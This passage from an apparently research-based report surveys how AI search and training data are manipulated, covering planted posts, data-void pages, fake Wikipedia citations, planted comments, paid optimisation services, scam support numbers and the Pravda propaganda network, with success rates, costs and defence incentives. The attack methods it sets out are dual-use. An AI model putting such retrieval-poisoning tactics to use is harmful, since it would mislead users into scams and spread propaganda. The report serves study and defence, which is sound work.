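The last column comes closest to measuring s, the share of answers that change in the benefit formula. It is about 20 times higher for the invented concept than for the real debate about programmers. That ratio is very rough, because only three answers about programmers repeated a planted detail. An article could also have made an answer more pessimistic about programmers without the answer repeating its made-up statistic, but the team did not measure such shifts.

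The keyboard did badly even though it was invented. The questions started with what would suit a particular user, then moved to comparisons and finally to whether to buy, and the answers to such questions can draw on pages about real keyboards. An invented product may therefore still face competition when someone asks what to buy.

The team then tried ten more invented subjects, including a snack shop, a theme park and a television show, with posts on three sites for each. Nine of the ten met the low bar for success, which was at least one citation or planted detail in 210 answers, but on average 28.8% of answers repeated a planted detail. The figure was 56.2% for a photography project and about 17% for both a smart door latch and a toy. Only a scented storage box failed, apparently because the platforms misread its name and searched for something else. DeepSeek did not cite any of the ten.

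### After the posts came down

For the first three subjects, the team kept asking questions for 15 days and deleted all 27 articles after day 11. Citations fell but did not stop. Doubao, owned by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, still cited the deleted articles about the invented concept on each of the last four days, and several other platforms occasionally cited deleted posts. Qwen had cited the keyboard articles before the deletion, and Yuanbao and Doubao started citing them afterwards. The platforms were probably using stored copies or an index they had not yet refreshed.

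Deleting posts therefore takes longer to work on the retrieval route than it seems. In the hiking-boot example, the seller loses money if the effect lasts less than 20 days. If a website removed the posts on day 18, the seller might still make a profit, provided stored copies kept working for a few more days. Nobody knows how long the citations would have lasted, because the team stopped checking after four days.

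### Where to post and how much

An attacker with a fixed budget can buy more posts or better placement for them. Liu and colleagues tested both and found that better placement was much more effective.

To test the effect of quantity, the researchers used six invented subjects and published between one and 20 articles about each on Sohu, a Chinese portal that several platforms cite. The last column shows what the results would cost at $10 per post, the invented price from the boot seller example.

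| Posts about the subject | Citations | Citations per post | Cost per citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24.0 | $0.42 |
| 2 | 61 | 30.5 | $0.33 |
| 5 | 65 | 13.0 | $0.77 |
| 10 | 80 | 8.0 | $1.25 |
| 15 | 98 | 6.5 | $1.53 |
| 20 | 128 | 6.4 | $1.56 |

Twenty posts received 5.3 times as many citations as one post, so citations per post fell from 24 to about 6. Even this comparison probably overstates the benefit of larger campaigns, because one answer can cite several of the 20 posts. The team seems to have asked each platform five questions per subject, which makes 50 answers. If so, about half of them cited the single post, and 20 posts could at most have doubled that number.

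The subjects also differed from row to row, and the team published the posts about them at different times. In the test with ten invented subjects, each had the same three posts, yet the number of answers citing them ranged from none to 122. Differences between subjects could easily account for part of the rise from 24 to 128, or hide a larger one. The table is therefore decent evidence that returns diminish, but it doesn't reliably show how fast.

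To test placement, the team chose five obscure travel destinations and wrote two matching articles about each. They put one on a site that the platforms had often cited in March and the other on a site the platforms had rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in an answer first. The team then kept adding articles to the less-cited sites. The best of these sites produced a citation or a planted detail only after 20 posts. The worst, a WordPress site that the team ran itself, received no citations in a week despite 40 posts.

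At $10 a post, the attacker would have spent $200 on the best of the weaker sites to match the effect of one post on a favoured site, and $400 on the WordPress site with no effect. It would therefore make sense to pay many times the going rate for a post on a favoured site. In the cost formula, a more expensive placement raises u, but it raises q by more.

A week is a short trial for a new website, though, and search engines may simply not have found the WordPress posts in time.

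### One page in a data void

A page on the attacker's own site can do well if search engines index the site. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) made up 56 false claims in business, health, law, politics and technology, and checked that the web had little or nothing on each. One was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Another called two-factor authentication "dual proof login shielding", to test whether an unfamiliar name for a familiar idea would leave a gap in the search results.

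The team published one page about each claim. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which gave 504 answers. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer cited the page, used its content without a citation, or listed it as a source. By that measure, 31% of attempts succeeded.

Success depended mainly on where the page was.

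| Site | Pages | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established, over six years old | 20 | 78.3% | 38.4% | 51.7% | 56% |
| New, submitted to Google by hand | 21 | 14.3% | 42.9% | 30.2% | 29% |
| New, not submitted | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Leaving out the last row raises the overall rate to 42.3%. The difference between the two lower rows costs almost nothing, since the new sites used GitHub's free hosting and the team only had to tell Google that the pages existed. An old domain with links from other sites takes money or years of work to get. It seems to have helped a great deal in influencing Gemini but not at all in influencing ChatGPT, although the claims also differed between the rows.

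The wording of the page mattered much less. The team first found that technical terms, statistics and citations of other sources all correlated with retrieval and citation in ChatGPT. They then included five such features in 46 of their pages and left them out of the other ten. The features made no detectable difference, and the team could rule out a doubling of the odds. This fits Chen and Koudas's finding that retrieval explains far more of the variation in citations than page features do.

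The kind of claim also mattered. Claims tied to a recent event succeeded most often, perhaps because search engines favour new pages. Conspiracy theories succeeded least often, and the team suspects that loaded questions make the systems more cautious.

#### Warnings and sceptical users

Of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page, 26.8% included a warning, such as a remark that the claim was unverified. The other 109, about 22% of all answers, passed on the claim without a warning. That share is a better estimate of how often the attack succeeded than the 31% of answers that cited or used a planted page.

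A sceptical tone gave users little protection. It lowered the attack's success rate from 31% for neutral questions to 28%, a difference that could easily be chance. Among answers that cited or used a planted page, however, 41% included a warning when the question was sceptical, compared with 16% when it was neutral. Using more of the attacker's vocabulary in the question raised the success rate to about 39%. Someone who copies phrases from a persuasive post about a fake supplement into a question is therefore somewhat more likely to get the false page back.

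#### Who asks the question

The experiment assumed that the user already had the attacker's words in mind. Guerra and colleagues use the example of an invented children's supplement, Ulvexa. Their results apply to a parent who asks whether Ulvexa is safe, but not to one who asks which supplements are safe for children, since nothing in that question leads to the planted page.

An attacker must therefore get people to ask about Ulvexa, for example by praising it in a parents' forum and urging readers to look it up. The whole study cost $1,080, or about $19 per claim, but this covered only the pages and answers, not attracting an audience. For an attacker who needs many people to ask, advertising could easily be the largest expense.

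### Three cheap demonstrations

Some individuals have published their own tests and recorded the time and money they spent. These are single cases without controls, so they show what is possible but provide little evidence of how often such attempts work.

In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes spending 20 minutes on an article for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a contest that never took place. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes his account of the results in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). In less than 24 hours, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating the ranking, but Claude was not. Some answers included a note that the article might be a joke. After Germain added a line saying that it was not satire, the systems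 seemed for a while to take it more seriously.

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that his site doesn't get much traffic. He also had little competition. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's data show a flat line for searches on the topic, so N in the benefit formula was close to zero until he wrote about the stunt.

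The publicity then filled the data void. A reader of Schneier's blog asked Grok about the champion and posted its reply, which called the article "deliberately fake" and recounted the whole affair. A data void can close quickly once other people write about the subject, which is a risk for any attacker whose success attracts attention.

Ron Stoner, who writes about computer security, invented a world championship for the real card game 6 Nimmt! and claimed to have won it. He registered a domain for about $12, published an AI-written press release about his victory there, and added a paragraph to the game's Wikipedia article that cited the press release. The work took about 20 minutes. Several leading chatbots then named him as the champion.

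A reader or AI system checking the claim in the Wikipedia article would have found a source that agreed with it, but both the claim and the source came from Stoner. Agreement between two pages is evidence only if the pages are independent, so a search system that counts sources without tracing where they got the claim will overrate this kind of support. As a simple check, Stoner suggests looking for recent edits whose only source is a domain registered at about the same time.

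The edit had stood since early 2025 and disappeared within minutes of Stoner's article about it in 2026. On a page that few people watch, an inconspicuous and plausible falsehood can last for months. Its author does not need to time the edit to get it into a snapshot, because the Wikimedia Foundation will have taken many snapshots in those months. The $12 Stoner spent may also have put his claim into training data, though he did not test for that.

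The largest of these stunts produced the least evidence about AI answers. Metehan, who blogs about search marketing, used AI to generate a statistics website with 60,000 pages covering 200 countries. This took less than half an hour and cost $10, about a sixtieth of a cent per page. GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data, requested pages from the site 30,000 times in 12 hours, although the domain was new and no other site linked to it.

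Crawled pages would still have to pass the developer's filters before being used for training, and a quality classifier might well reject thousands of pages built from one template. A crawler's visit also does not mean that AI search will cite the page. Metehan expects sites like this to get some traffic from Google at first, followed by "a slow bleed over a few months" as reviewers and updates to the ranking software catch them. The experiment mainly shows that the cost of producing pages is no longer an obstacle.

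### Comments on pages people already read

An attacker can add text to a page that AI search already finds. In the best-known test of this, a simulation by Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech, a short planted text got a fictional product into 22% to 37% of reports. The team simulated the comments because they considered it unethical to plant false text where real readers would see it. They attacked only open-source agents, so they did not test the claim in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that such a snippet is often enough to manipulate the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search.

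The searches were real, however, and they test whether an attacker can target a deep-research agent without knowing its queries, which the other experiments leave open. The agent writes its own queries, so an attacker cannot know them in advance. Zhang and colleagues found that this hardly matters on some topics, because different queries keep returning the same pages. For questions about cancelling Comcast's internet service, one agent found 48 user-written pages that came up for at least two questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research cited a single YouTube video on that topic 19 times. An attacker can find such pages by running a few dozen searches.

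There was little to exploit on other topics. Questions about weight-loss supplements produced at most one recurring user-written page per agent, perhaps because health authorities and other publishers already cover the subject.

Once an agent had read the planted text, the results also depended on the product and, to some extent, on the text's length. When agents retrieved the page, their reports named a fictional roadside-assistance company 67% to 100% of the time, but a fictional cryptocurrency at most 30% of the time. The team suggests that the roadside company blended into a discussion of alternatives, while the model was more cautious about an unknown investment. Text of about eight words got the product into 15% to 43% of reports, and for two of the agents, a single sentence of about 20 words worked as well as anything longer.

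Nobody has measured how long a planted comment of this kind would stay up. Reddit supplied more than half of the user-written pages that each of the three agents retrieved, and Liu and colleagues recorded a high risk of deletion there. If, for example, moderators removed two in three comments before an agent read them, the 22% to 37% would fall to between 7% and 12%.

### Subjects with competing sources

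Most of these experiments used invented claims that appeared nowhere else, so the researchers knew that any answer containing one came from their page. They also had a duty to avoid harm, so Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, elections and public safety from their tests, and Guerra and colleagues discarded claims that overlapped with existing harmful stories. As a result, there is hardly any experimental evidence on the subjects where manipulation would do the most damage.

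The limited evidence suggests that competing content does a lot to protect answers from planted details. Nine articles about junior programmers, posted on sites chosen because the platforms favored them, got a planted detail into about 1% of answers. Liu and colleagues think busier commercial or political subjects might require more posts, older accounts or signs of reader interest, but they did not test any of these.

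Guerra and colleagues did not systematically test well-covered subjects, but one of their cases comes close. They attached a nonsensical claim about a company selling acrylic nails to the heavily covered Epstein files, and it got into one of nine answers. A claim about fungus-based plastic, attached to an energy conference and published on the same kind of site, also got into one of nine, so the first result is weak evidence that news coverage keeps a planted page out of answers. They argue that a fair comparison would have to keep the topic the same while changing how much the web says about it, which is difficult to arrange.

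A brand's official page may not be enough to counter false content about it. Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools, invented a brand and published conflicting accounts of it. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* reports that Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Mode all gave more weight to a fake investigation on the blogging site Medium than to the brand's own FAQ, and repeated the fake article's claims about who founded the company and where. Another model made nothing up but never used the brand's official pages, which would be little help to a new company. Many small businesses have only one official page, so they could be vulnerable too, though Ahrefs has an interest in making brands worry about AI search and tested only one invented company.

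An attacker's chance of success also depends on the goal. The reports in the Cornell Tech experiment covered subjects with plenty of honest pages to draw on, such as antivirus software and restaurants in Austin, yet the fictional products still got in. A list of recommendations can include another name without dropping the existing ones. In the team's example, the report still recommended a famous local restaurant and added the fictional one further down. Changing the answer to a question with only one answer is probably much harder, because the attacker has to displace what the other sources say. A seller in a crowded market may therefore do better than someone trying to reverse a well-documented fact.

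Low success rates on popular subjects can also understate the benefit to an attacker, which depends on N·s, the number of questions times the share of answers that change. Suppose people ask about an invented remedy ten times a day and about headaches 10,000 times a day. An attacker would change two answers a day about the remedy at the 20% success rate Liu and colleagues got for their invented concept, but 100 a day about headaches at the 1% they got for the real debate. At these rates, the popular subject is the better target if people ask about it more than 20 times as often, and most popular subjects easily exceed that. The 1% may not hold for medical questions, where the competing pages include those of hospitals and health agencies.

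Real subjects that few people write about, such as a small firm, a minor card game or a remote town, fall between the two. The five travel destinations were of this kind, and in every case one article on a favoured site was enough to show up in an answer. People occasionally ask about such subjects without an attacker prompting them. Someone who asks an AI system whether a small firm is honest may be about to hire it, so a rival could gain a lot from changing only a few answers a month.

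## Campaigns and paid services observed in use

A rival who wants to change a few AI answers about a small firm can hire someone to do it. Companies sell generative engine optimization by subscription, and at least one vendor sells posts in small batches. Fraudsters, governments and activists are also trying to influence AI systems. Most of the evidence is about what these groups publish, and much less of it shows that the published content changed an AI answer.

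### What GEO vendors charge

Liu and colleagues looked for GEO vendors between January 2025 and March 2026 and found 13, eight in the Chinese market and five in the English-language market. Eight of the 13 listed an entry price.

| Market | Entry price as listed | Price per year | Advertises posting on other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | $280 a year | $280 | Yes |
| English | $29 a month | $348 | No |
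| Chinese | $1,000 a year | $1,000 | No |
| English | $99 a month | $1,188 | No |
| Chinese | $700 a quarter | $2,800 | Yes |
| English | $250 a month | $3,000 | No |
| Chinese | $1,130 a month | $13,560 | Yes |
| English | $2,500 a month | $30,000 | No |

The median is about $2,000 a year, but the vendors sell different things. The English-language services mostly track how AI systems describe a brand and help the customer write content, which is close to ordinary marketing software. Six vendors, all Chinese, also advertise posting on other people's sites. (The paper's text counts only three, perhaps because only three said where they post.)

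Vendors claimed between five and 800 clients. Those numbers are advertising and don't show that the services work. Chen and Koudas found that page features explain very little of the variation in citations, which gives some reason to doubt services that only improve a customer's own pages.

### A $14 purchase

Liu and colleagues also bought a service, posing as researchers who wanted more attention for a recent publication. They made up an imaging technique called "PedoSAT photoacoustic cryo-microtomography" and checked that AI systems and search engines had no information about it. The vendor offered a managed plan for $140 a year and a self-service plan for $70, but the team chose the cheapest option, at $14.

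The vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese sites within 28 minutes of payment. An hour later, ByteDance's Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated some of the made-up details.

Each post cost about $1.08. At that price, the boot seller's ten attempts in the earlier example would cost about $11 instead of $100. The vendor also saved the customer most of the fixed cost. It posted from accounts that had previously promoted unrelated businesses, so the customer didn't have to build up an account or work out which sites AI systems cite. If the boot seller's fixed cost fell to zero, the total would drop from $400 to $111, and the expected cost of getting caught would make up 90% of it.

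One purchase isn't enough to estimate how often such services succeed. With one success in one attempt, the true success rate could be as low as 2.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. The subject was also a data void, where planted text is most effective. The team stopped checking an hour after the vendor delivered the posts, too soon to tell how long the effect lasted or whether it would later appear on other platforms.

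The purchase also doesn't show that the vendor has any special influence over AI systems. In the team's own tests, AI systems readily cited a single post on Sohu, one of the sites the vendor used, so the customer may have paid only for convenience.

It is very hard for outsiders to tell how common these purchases are, because a cited page doesn't show who paid for it. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that suddenly change subject and for near-identical posts appearing on several sites at about the same time. Honest marketing can produce the same signs, so they are only a reason to investigate.

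### False support numbers

A fraudster may only need an AI system to repeat a phone number. In September 2026, Israeli security researchers described a campaign of this kind, which they named Dark Sourcery. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), scammers publish large numbers of posts, PDF files, reviews and fake support pages containing false contact details for well-known companies. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI summaries sometimes repeat these details. A traveller who wants to change a flight, for example, then reaches a fake call centre that asks for card details or charges much more than the airline would.

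The researchers detected attacks on 374 brands, reportedly including Delta, Lufthansa and Wells Fargo. This figure counts targets and doesn't measure how often an AI system gave out a false number. The researchers built the detection system they used, so they may have a commercial interest in the threat looking large.

Google told them that such misinformation was outside the scope of its programme for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed their report because the results could not be reliably reproduced. AI search answers vary so much that reproducibility is a poor guide to harm, though requiring it may be sensible for software bugs. If one answer in 20 contained a false number, an engineer could easily miss it, but 500 of every 10,000 people who asked would receive it.

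Other companies have reported similar scams. Gizmodo describes findings from Aurascape, an AI security company, about planted phone numbers in Perplexity and Google's AI summaries. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes scam numbers in searches for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App support. Some of the scammers targeted people trying to report an earlier fraud, who were probably in a hurry. Graphika sells research on online threats, so it also gains from concern about them, but all these firms are unlikely to have reported the same problem if it didn't exist.

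Members of the public have also reported scams. In 2025, a cruise customer called a number from Google's AI results and gave his credit card details to the person who answered before realising it was a scam. Tech Edition (2025) reports that he narrowly avoided losing money. In a similar case, the people behind a false Southwest Airlines number allegedly tried to charge customers hundreds of dollars for fixes as simple as correcting a misspelt name.

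At those prices, fraud pays much better than selling boots. Suppose one in ten people who receive a false number pay $300 (both figures are invented). Each changed answer is then worth $30 to the scammer, compared with $2 to the boot seller, and one would cover a $14 batch of posts. Gizmodo points out that scammers have planted false numbers in ordinary search results for years. Their existing pages may now reach AI users at no extra cost.

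### Fake and abandoned shops

Podqi, which sells protection against counterfeits, tested how often AI systems direct shoppers to risky websites. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers. Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, and in about 9% overall.

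Podqi counted every mention of a risky site, even in a warning. Of the answers that mentioned a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there, 9% warned against it, and 34% made no comment (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). About 5% of all answers therefore recommended a risky site. In one, Perplexity described an unrelated website as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the goods were authentic.

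Only some of this is manipulation. Questions about regional websites and international delivery produced risky addresses 16% of the time, partly because the AI systems made up regional shops for brands that had none. Podqi also included sellers of suspected counterfeits, who may have done nothing to attract AI systems. Podqi sells brand protection, so it has a reason to define risk broadly.

The results can also change quickly. The share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month. Podqi used prepared questions and did not measure how many people followed the links or lost money.

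Podqi's definition of a risky site includes abandoned domains, which could be especially valuable to a fraudster. Someone who buys a lapsed domain that AI systems already recommend also takes over the recommendation. This resembles split-view poisoning, except that the target is a live answer instead of a training set. The buyer doesn't have to compete for a place in the search results, and a domain can cost as little as the $12 Ron Stoner paid for the one in his card-game hoax. Antipov raises this risk but gives no real example.

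Small brands were about twice as likely as well-known ones to have risky links in answers about them. A well-known brand can face a similar risk if it loses its website. The British retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and the clothing chain Next absorbed it. By June, according to TechSpot's *PSA*, ChatGPT was linking to cloned Russell & Bromley shops that took payment and delivered nothing. Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, found the links.

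Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that the model behind ChatGPT may have been "poisoned". Web search is a simpler explanation. People were still looking for the brand, and an AI system that searched for it would have found the clones but no official shop. A data void can't explain every case, though, because Ask Silver also found links to clones of Dunelm, a home furnishings chain that still has its own website. The report gives no rate for either brand, so these cases show only that such links can appear.

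### The Pravda network

The best-known propaganda campaign in this area is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites produce no original content and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found that the network published up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025. Pulse-Z reports that it published about 6,000 a day in 2024.

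Publishing on this scale need not be expensive. At the price Metehan paid for AI-generated pages, 23,000 pages a day would cost about $4. Hosting and translation would add to the cost, but the network's size is not good evidence that its owners spend a lot on it or that it works.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks misinformation, argued in March 2025 that the Pravda network does influence chatbots. It asked chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that Pravda was "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots. The quote describes data that chatbots retrieve, although Meduza's headline refers to training data.

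Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion from a small audit in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They reasoned that if the network had broadly influenced AI systems, its sites would appear in answers to both general and specific questions about the war. In the audit, chatbots made false claims in 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%, mostly to debunk them, according to the team's Al Jazeera article, *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*. The references were concentrated in questions that mainstream outlets covered poorly, so the team attributed the references to data voids.

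The gap between 33% and 5% is probably due largely to the questions asked. NewsGuard asked about claims it already knew the network had spread, so there was always a planted page to find, and many of those claims probably had little honest coverage. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap between an invented concept and a real debate in their controlled tests.

NewsGuard has also found similar rates for other campaigns. Lawfare reports that in July 2024, 31.75% of chatbot answers repeated claims from Storm-1516, a Russian operation that used fake local newspapers with names like the "Boston Times". A rate of about a third may reflect how NewsGuard tests chatbots more than how much Pravda publishes. *AI chatbot disinformation doubles in a year* (Cimpanu, 2025) reports that the rate in NewsGuard's audit of false news claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, but that audit was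 not limited to Pravda.

The data void and flooding explanations are compatible. A network that publishes thousands of articles a day will cover many subjects that nobody else does, and a chatbot asked about one of those subjects may use a Pravda page because it finds little else. Most of the articles may still be wasted, since Guerra and colleagues found that a single page can be enough to fill a void.

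The disagreement matters more for remedies. If chatbots use Pravda only when they have nothing better, publishing reliable pages on neglected subjects should solve much of the problem. If the network can outcompete good sources, AI companies would have to block it. Blocking 150 known websites is easy, and the case for it holds either way, but it wouldn't stop the same claims from reaching AI systems through other sites.

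### Audits from 2026

Two of the three audits from 2026 suggest that chatbots now handle propaganda fairly well, but the third, by the British think tank Demos, is more concerning. Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% refuted them.

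The remaining 31% used the organisation's claims without mentioning where they came from. The failure rate is nearly half if those answers count as failures and about 17% if they don't. Demos's result is therefore hard to compare with the earlier figures, which also came from different questions and models.

In August, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). In one question, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. The chatbots also debunked most of the other stories. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

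That weakness could matter a great deal because people see these summaries whenever they use an ordinary search engine, even if they didn't want an AI answer.

The most systematic audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), came out in December and describes a system they built to test chatbots on a large scale. They found that leading chatbots were much less likely to repeat or cite Kremlin propaganda than earlier work had suggested, particularly when asked about Ukraine in general. More than half of the answers that did give the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

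Greene and Shapiro say the earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. But a small sample makes an estimate less precise, not necessarily too high by itself. The choice of questions probably matters more, though it can't explain the whole difference, because Greene and Shapiro also found lower rates when they asked specifically about stories the Kremlin was promoting. Chatbots may also have improved since 2025.

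### Whether propaganda has reached the training data

None of these audits shows that the Pravda network has changed what a model learned in training. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots and could pose long-term risks.

The network publishes enough text for an effect to be possible. At its peak rate, it would produce about 8.4 million articles a year. If 15% passed a developer's filters, as in the Olmo 3 data, and each contained 500 tokens (an invented figure), they would total about 630 million tokens, or roughly 0.01% of Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion. That proportion shifted the preferences of Graf and colleagues' small models before tuning, but tuning would probably remove most of the effect.

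The real share is probably much lower. The network republishes other people's articles, so deduplication would remove many of them. Olmo 3's filters also discard everything that isn't in English. The articles cover many subjects, while each of Graf's doses promoted one side of a single rivalry. If 1% of the articles were about a particular claim, those articles would make up at most 0.0001% of the training data, a tenth of the lowest dose Graf's team tested.

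A smaller but apparently more expensive campaign has the same problem. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank whose website published about 100 reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, found that an advertising firm had created the site and had received nearly $1 million from the Israeli government through subcontracts. The Guardian called the campaign an "effort to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments".

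If the whole payment went to the reports, each cost nearly $10,000, about 9,000 times as much as one of the GEO vendor's posts, though the money may well have covered other work too. The reports contained more than half a million words, only about a hundred-thousandth of one percent of Olmo 3's training data. They would have a much better chance of influencing AI search than of influencing a model through training, especially on narrow questions where few other pages compete. No published measurement shows that they did either, so the payment is good evidence of what the client wanted but very weak evidence that the reports had any effect.

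### Activists who want to damage AI models

In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement of activists who want to make AI models less useful to everyone by feeding future models misleading or corrupted material. The article describes data poisoning as a real area of security research, but nobody seems to have measured any effect from the movement.

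The research suggests that these activists have chosen one of the hardest goals. The 250-document backdoor wouldn't help them, because ordinary users would never type its trigger. Halder and colleagues found that general damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, so activists would have to add more poisoned documents as training sets grow.

Detection and filtering may be bigger obstacles for activists than money. To reach 0.1% of Olmo 3's training data, they would need about 3.3 million documents of the length Souly's team used. If 15% of pages passed the filters, they would have to publish 22 million, which would cost less than $4,000 at Metehan's price. But that many pages would make up 1% of Common Crawl's latest archive, and a developer would have a good chance of noticing them. Filters, quality classifiers and rewriting also tend to remove corrupted text.

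Plausible falsehoods would survive better than nonsense, but they would also mislead people who read the pages. An activist who wants to hurt AI companies could therefore harm the public as much as the models.

### Why the confirmed cases involve retrieval

In the strongest case, the $14 purchase, Liu and colleagues could trace the payment to a post and then to an AI answer. This was possible because AI search usually links to its sources, so anyone can open the cited page, check when it appeared and ask the question again.

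Influence through training data is hard to trace because a model doesn't cite the pages it learned from, and any effect appears months later, mixed with the effects of everything else in the data. Proving that a campaign caused it would usually require a copy of the model trained without the planted text, or a made-up detail that appeared only in that text. AI companies are in the best position to run these tests, but they have little reason to publish embarrassing results.

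The lack of confirmed training attacks is weak evidence that narrow attacks haven't happened. Ordinary audit questions wouldn't set off a backdoor with an unusual trigger, and they could easily miss a false belief about one small company. Carlini and colleagues looked for past attacks that used expired domains and found none, but their search covered only a small part of that one method.

Broad effects would be harder to hide, because an audit measures a chatbot's answers regardless of how the content got there. If Pravda had greatly changed what models learned about Ukraine, chatbots should have repeated its claims more often when Greene and Shapiro or Alyukov and colleagues asked general questions. Web search could have hidden some of the effect by giving the chatbots better sources as they answered. Still, the difficulty of detection explains the lack of narrow cases much better than the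 lack of broad ones.

Retrieval attacks would probably be more common even if both kinds were equally easy to detect, because the attacker can check the results much sooner.

Researchers could test for training effects without a company's help by using Olmo 3, whose training data is public. They could count the Pravda network's pages in that data, then ask the model, without web search, about claims that appear only on those pages. The data ends in 2024, so the test would miss the network's later growth, but it would show whether a real propaganda campaign had already affected a model.

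## When attacking pays: models of incentives and defence

The cost formula treats each attacker as acting alone, but a seller who manipulates AI search takes customers from rivals, who can retaliate. Nestaas and colleagues found that each seller gains by attacking, but all of them lose if everyone attacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome can be better if the same sellers compete for years, because a seller who attacks first risks its own future profits.

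Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, worked out when that risk is enough to stop two sellers from attacking. This matters to defenders because some measures that make attacks less successful could also make them more common.

### Two sellers and four payoffs

In Hu's model, two sellers offer equally good products and share a market. In each round, both decide whether to manipulate the AI system's ranking, and afterwards each sees what the other did. The market's total profit in a round counts as 1, and three numbers determine how the sellers divide it:

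- p is the chance that an attack succeeds. A seller whose attack succeeds alone takes the whole market for that round.
- c is the cost of an attack, as a share of the market's profit in a round.
- β is the share of the market's value that is left if both attacks succeed. It is below 1 because conflicting manipulation makes the answers worse and users trust them less.

The last column of the table shows the payoffs if p is 25%, c is 0.01 and β is 0.8.

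| What happens | Payoff to a seller | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks (R) | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| Only this seller attacks (T) | p + (1 − p)/2 − c | 0.615 |
| Only the rival attacks (S) | (1 − p)/2 | 0.375 |
| Both attack (Q) | βp²/2 + p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 − c | 0.484 |

In a single round, each seller does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Over many rounds, the result depends on the sellers' patience. Hu measures this with a discount factor, δ, the value today of a dollar of profit in the next round. A seller with a δ of 0.9 values that dollar at 90 cents.

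Suppose that after one attack, both sellers attack forever. A seller who never attacks earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. A seller who attacks first earns T once and Q in every later round, which is worth T + δQ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as profitable if δ is no lower than

δ* = (T − R)/(T − Q) = (p − 2c)/(p − βp² + p²)

The higher this threshold, the more patient both sellers must be for the truce to last. The next table keeps c at 0.01 and β at 0.8.

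| Success rate p | One-time gain from attacking first (T − R) | Loss in each later round (R − Q) | Threshold δ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.59 |
| 25% | 0.115 | 0.016 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.465 | 0.100 | 0.82 |

The two higher rates come from the laboratory tests that Hu used to choose realistic values, and they assume the AI system has already found the attacker's page. A $14 batch of posts would have a cost of 0.01 in a market with $1,400 of profit per round.

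### How a partial defence can backfire

A defence that cuts the success rate from 95% to 25% reduces the gain from breaking the truce by about 75%. It reduces the later losses by about 84%, because both attacks now succeed together in only 6% of rounds, down from 90%. Since the losses shrink more than the gain, the threshold for δ rises from 0.82 to 0.88. Two sellers with a δ of 0.85 would hold back before the defence and attack after it. The threshold peaks at a success rate of about 34%, and the rate has to fall below 13% before the truce is more secure than it was at 95%.

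The defence can still be worthwhile, because it changes the behaviour only of sellers with a δ between 0.82 and 0.88. Less patient sellers attack with or without it, and it cuts the share of rounds in which at least one attack succeeds from nearly 100% to 44%.

The backfire also depends on how sellers retaliate and how they pay for attacks. Hu worked out the threshold for a seller who retaliates once and then forgives, and for an attack with a one-time cost, such as developing software.

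| Assumption | δ* at 5% | δ* at 25% | δ* at 95% |
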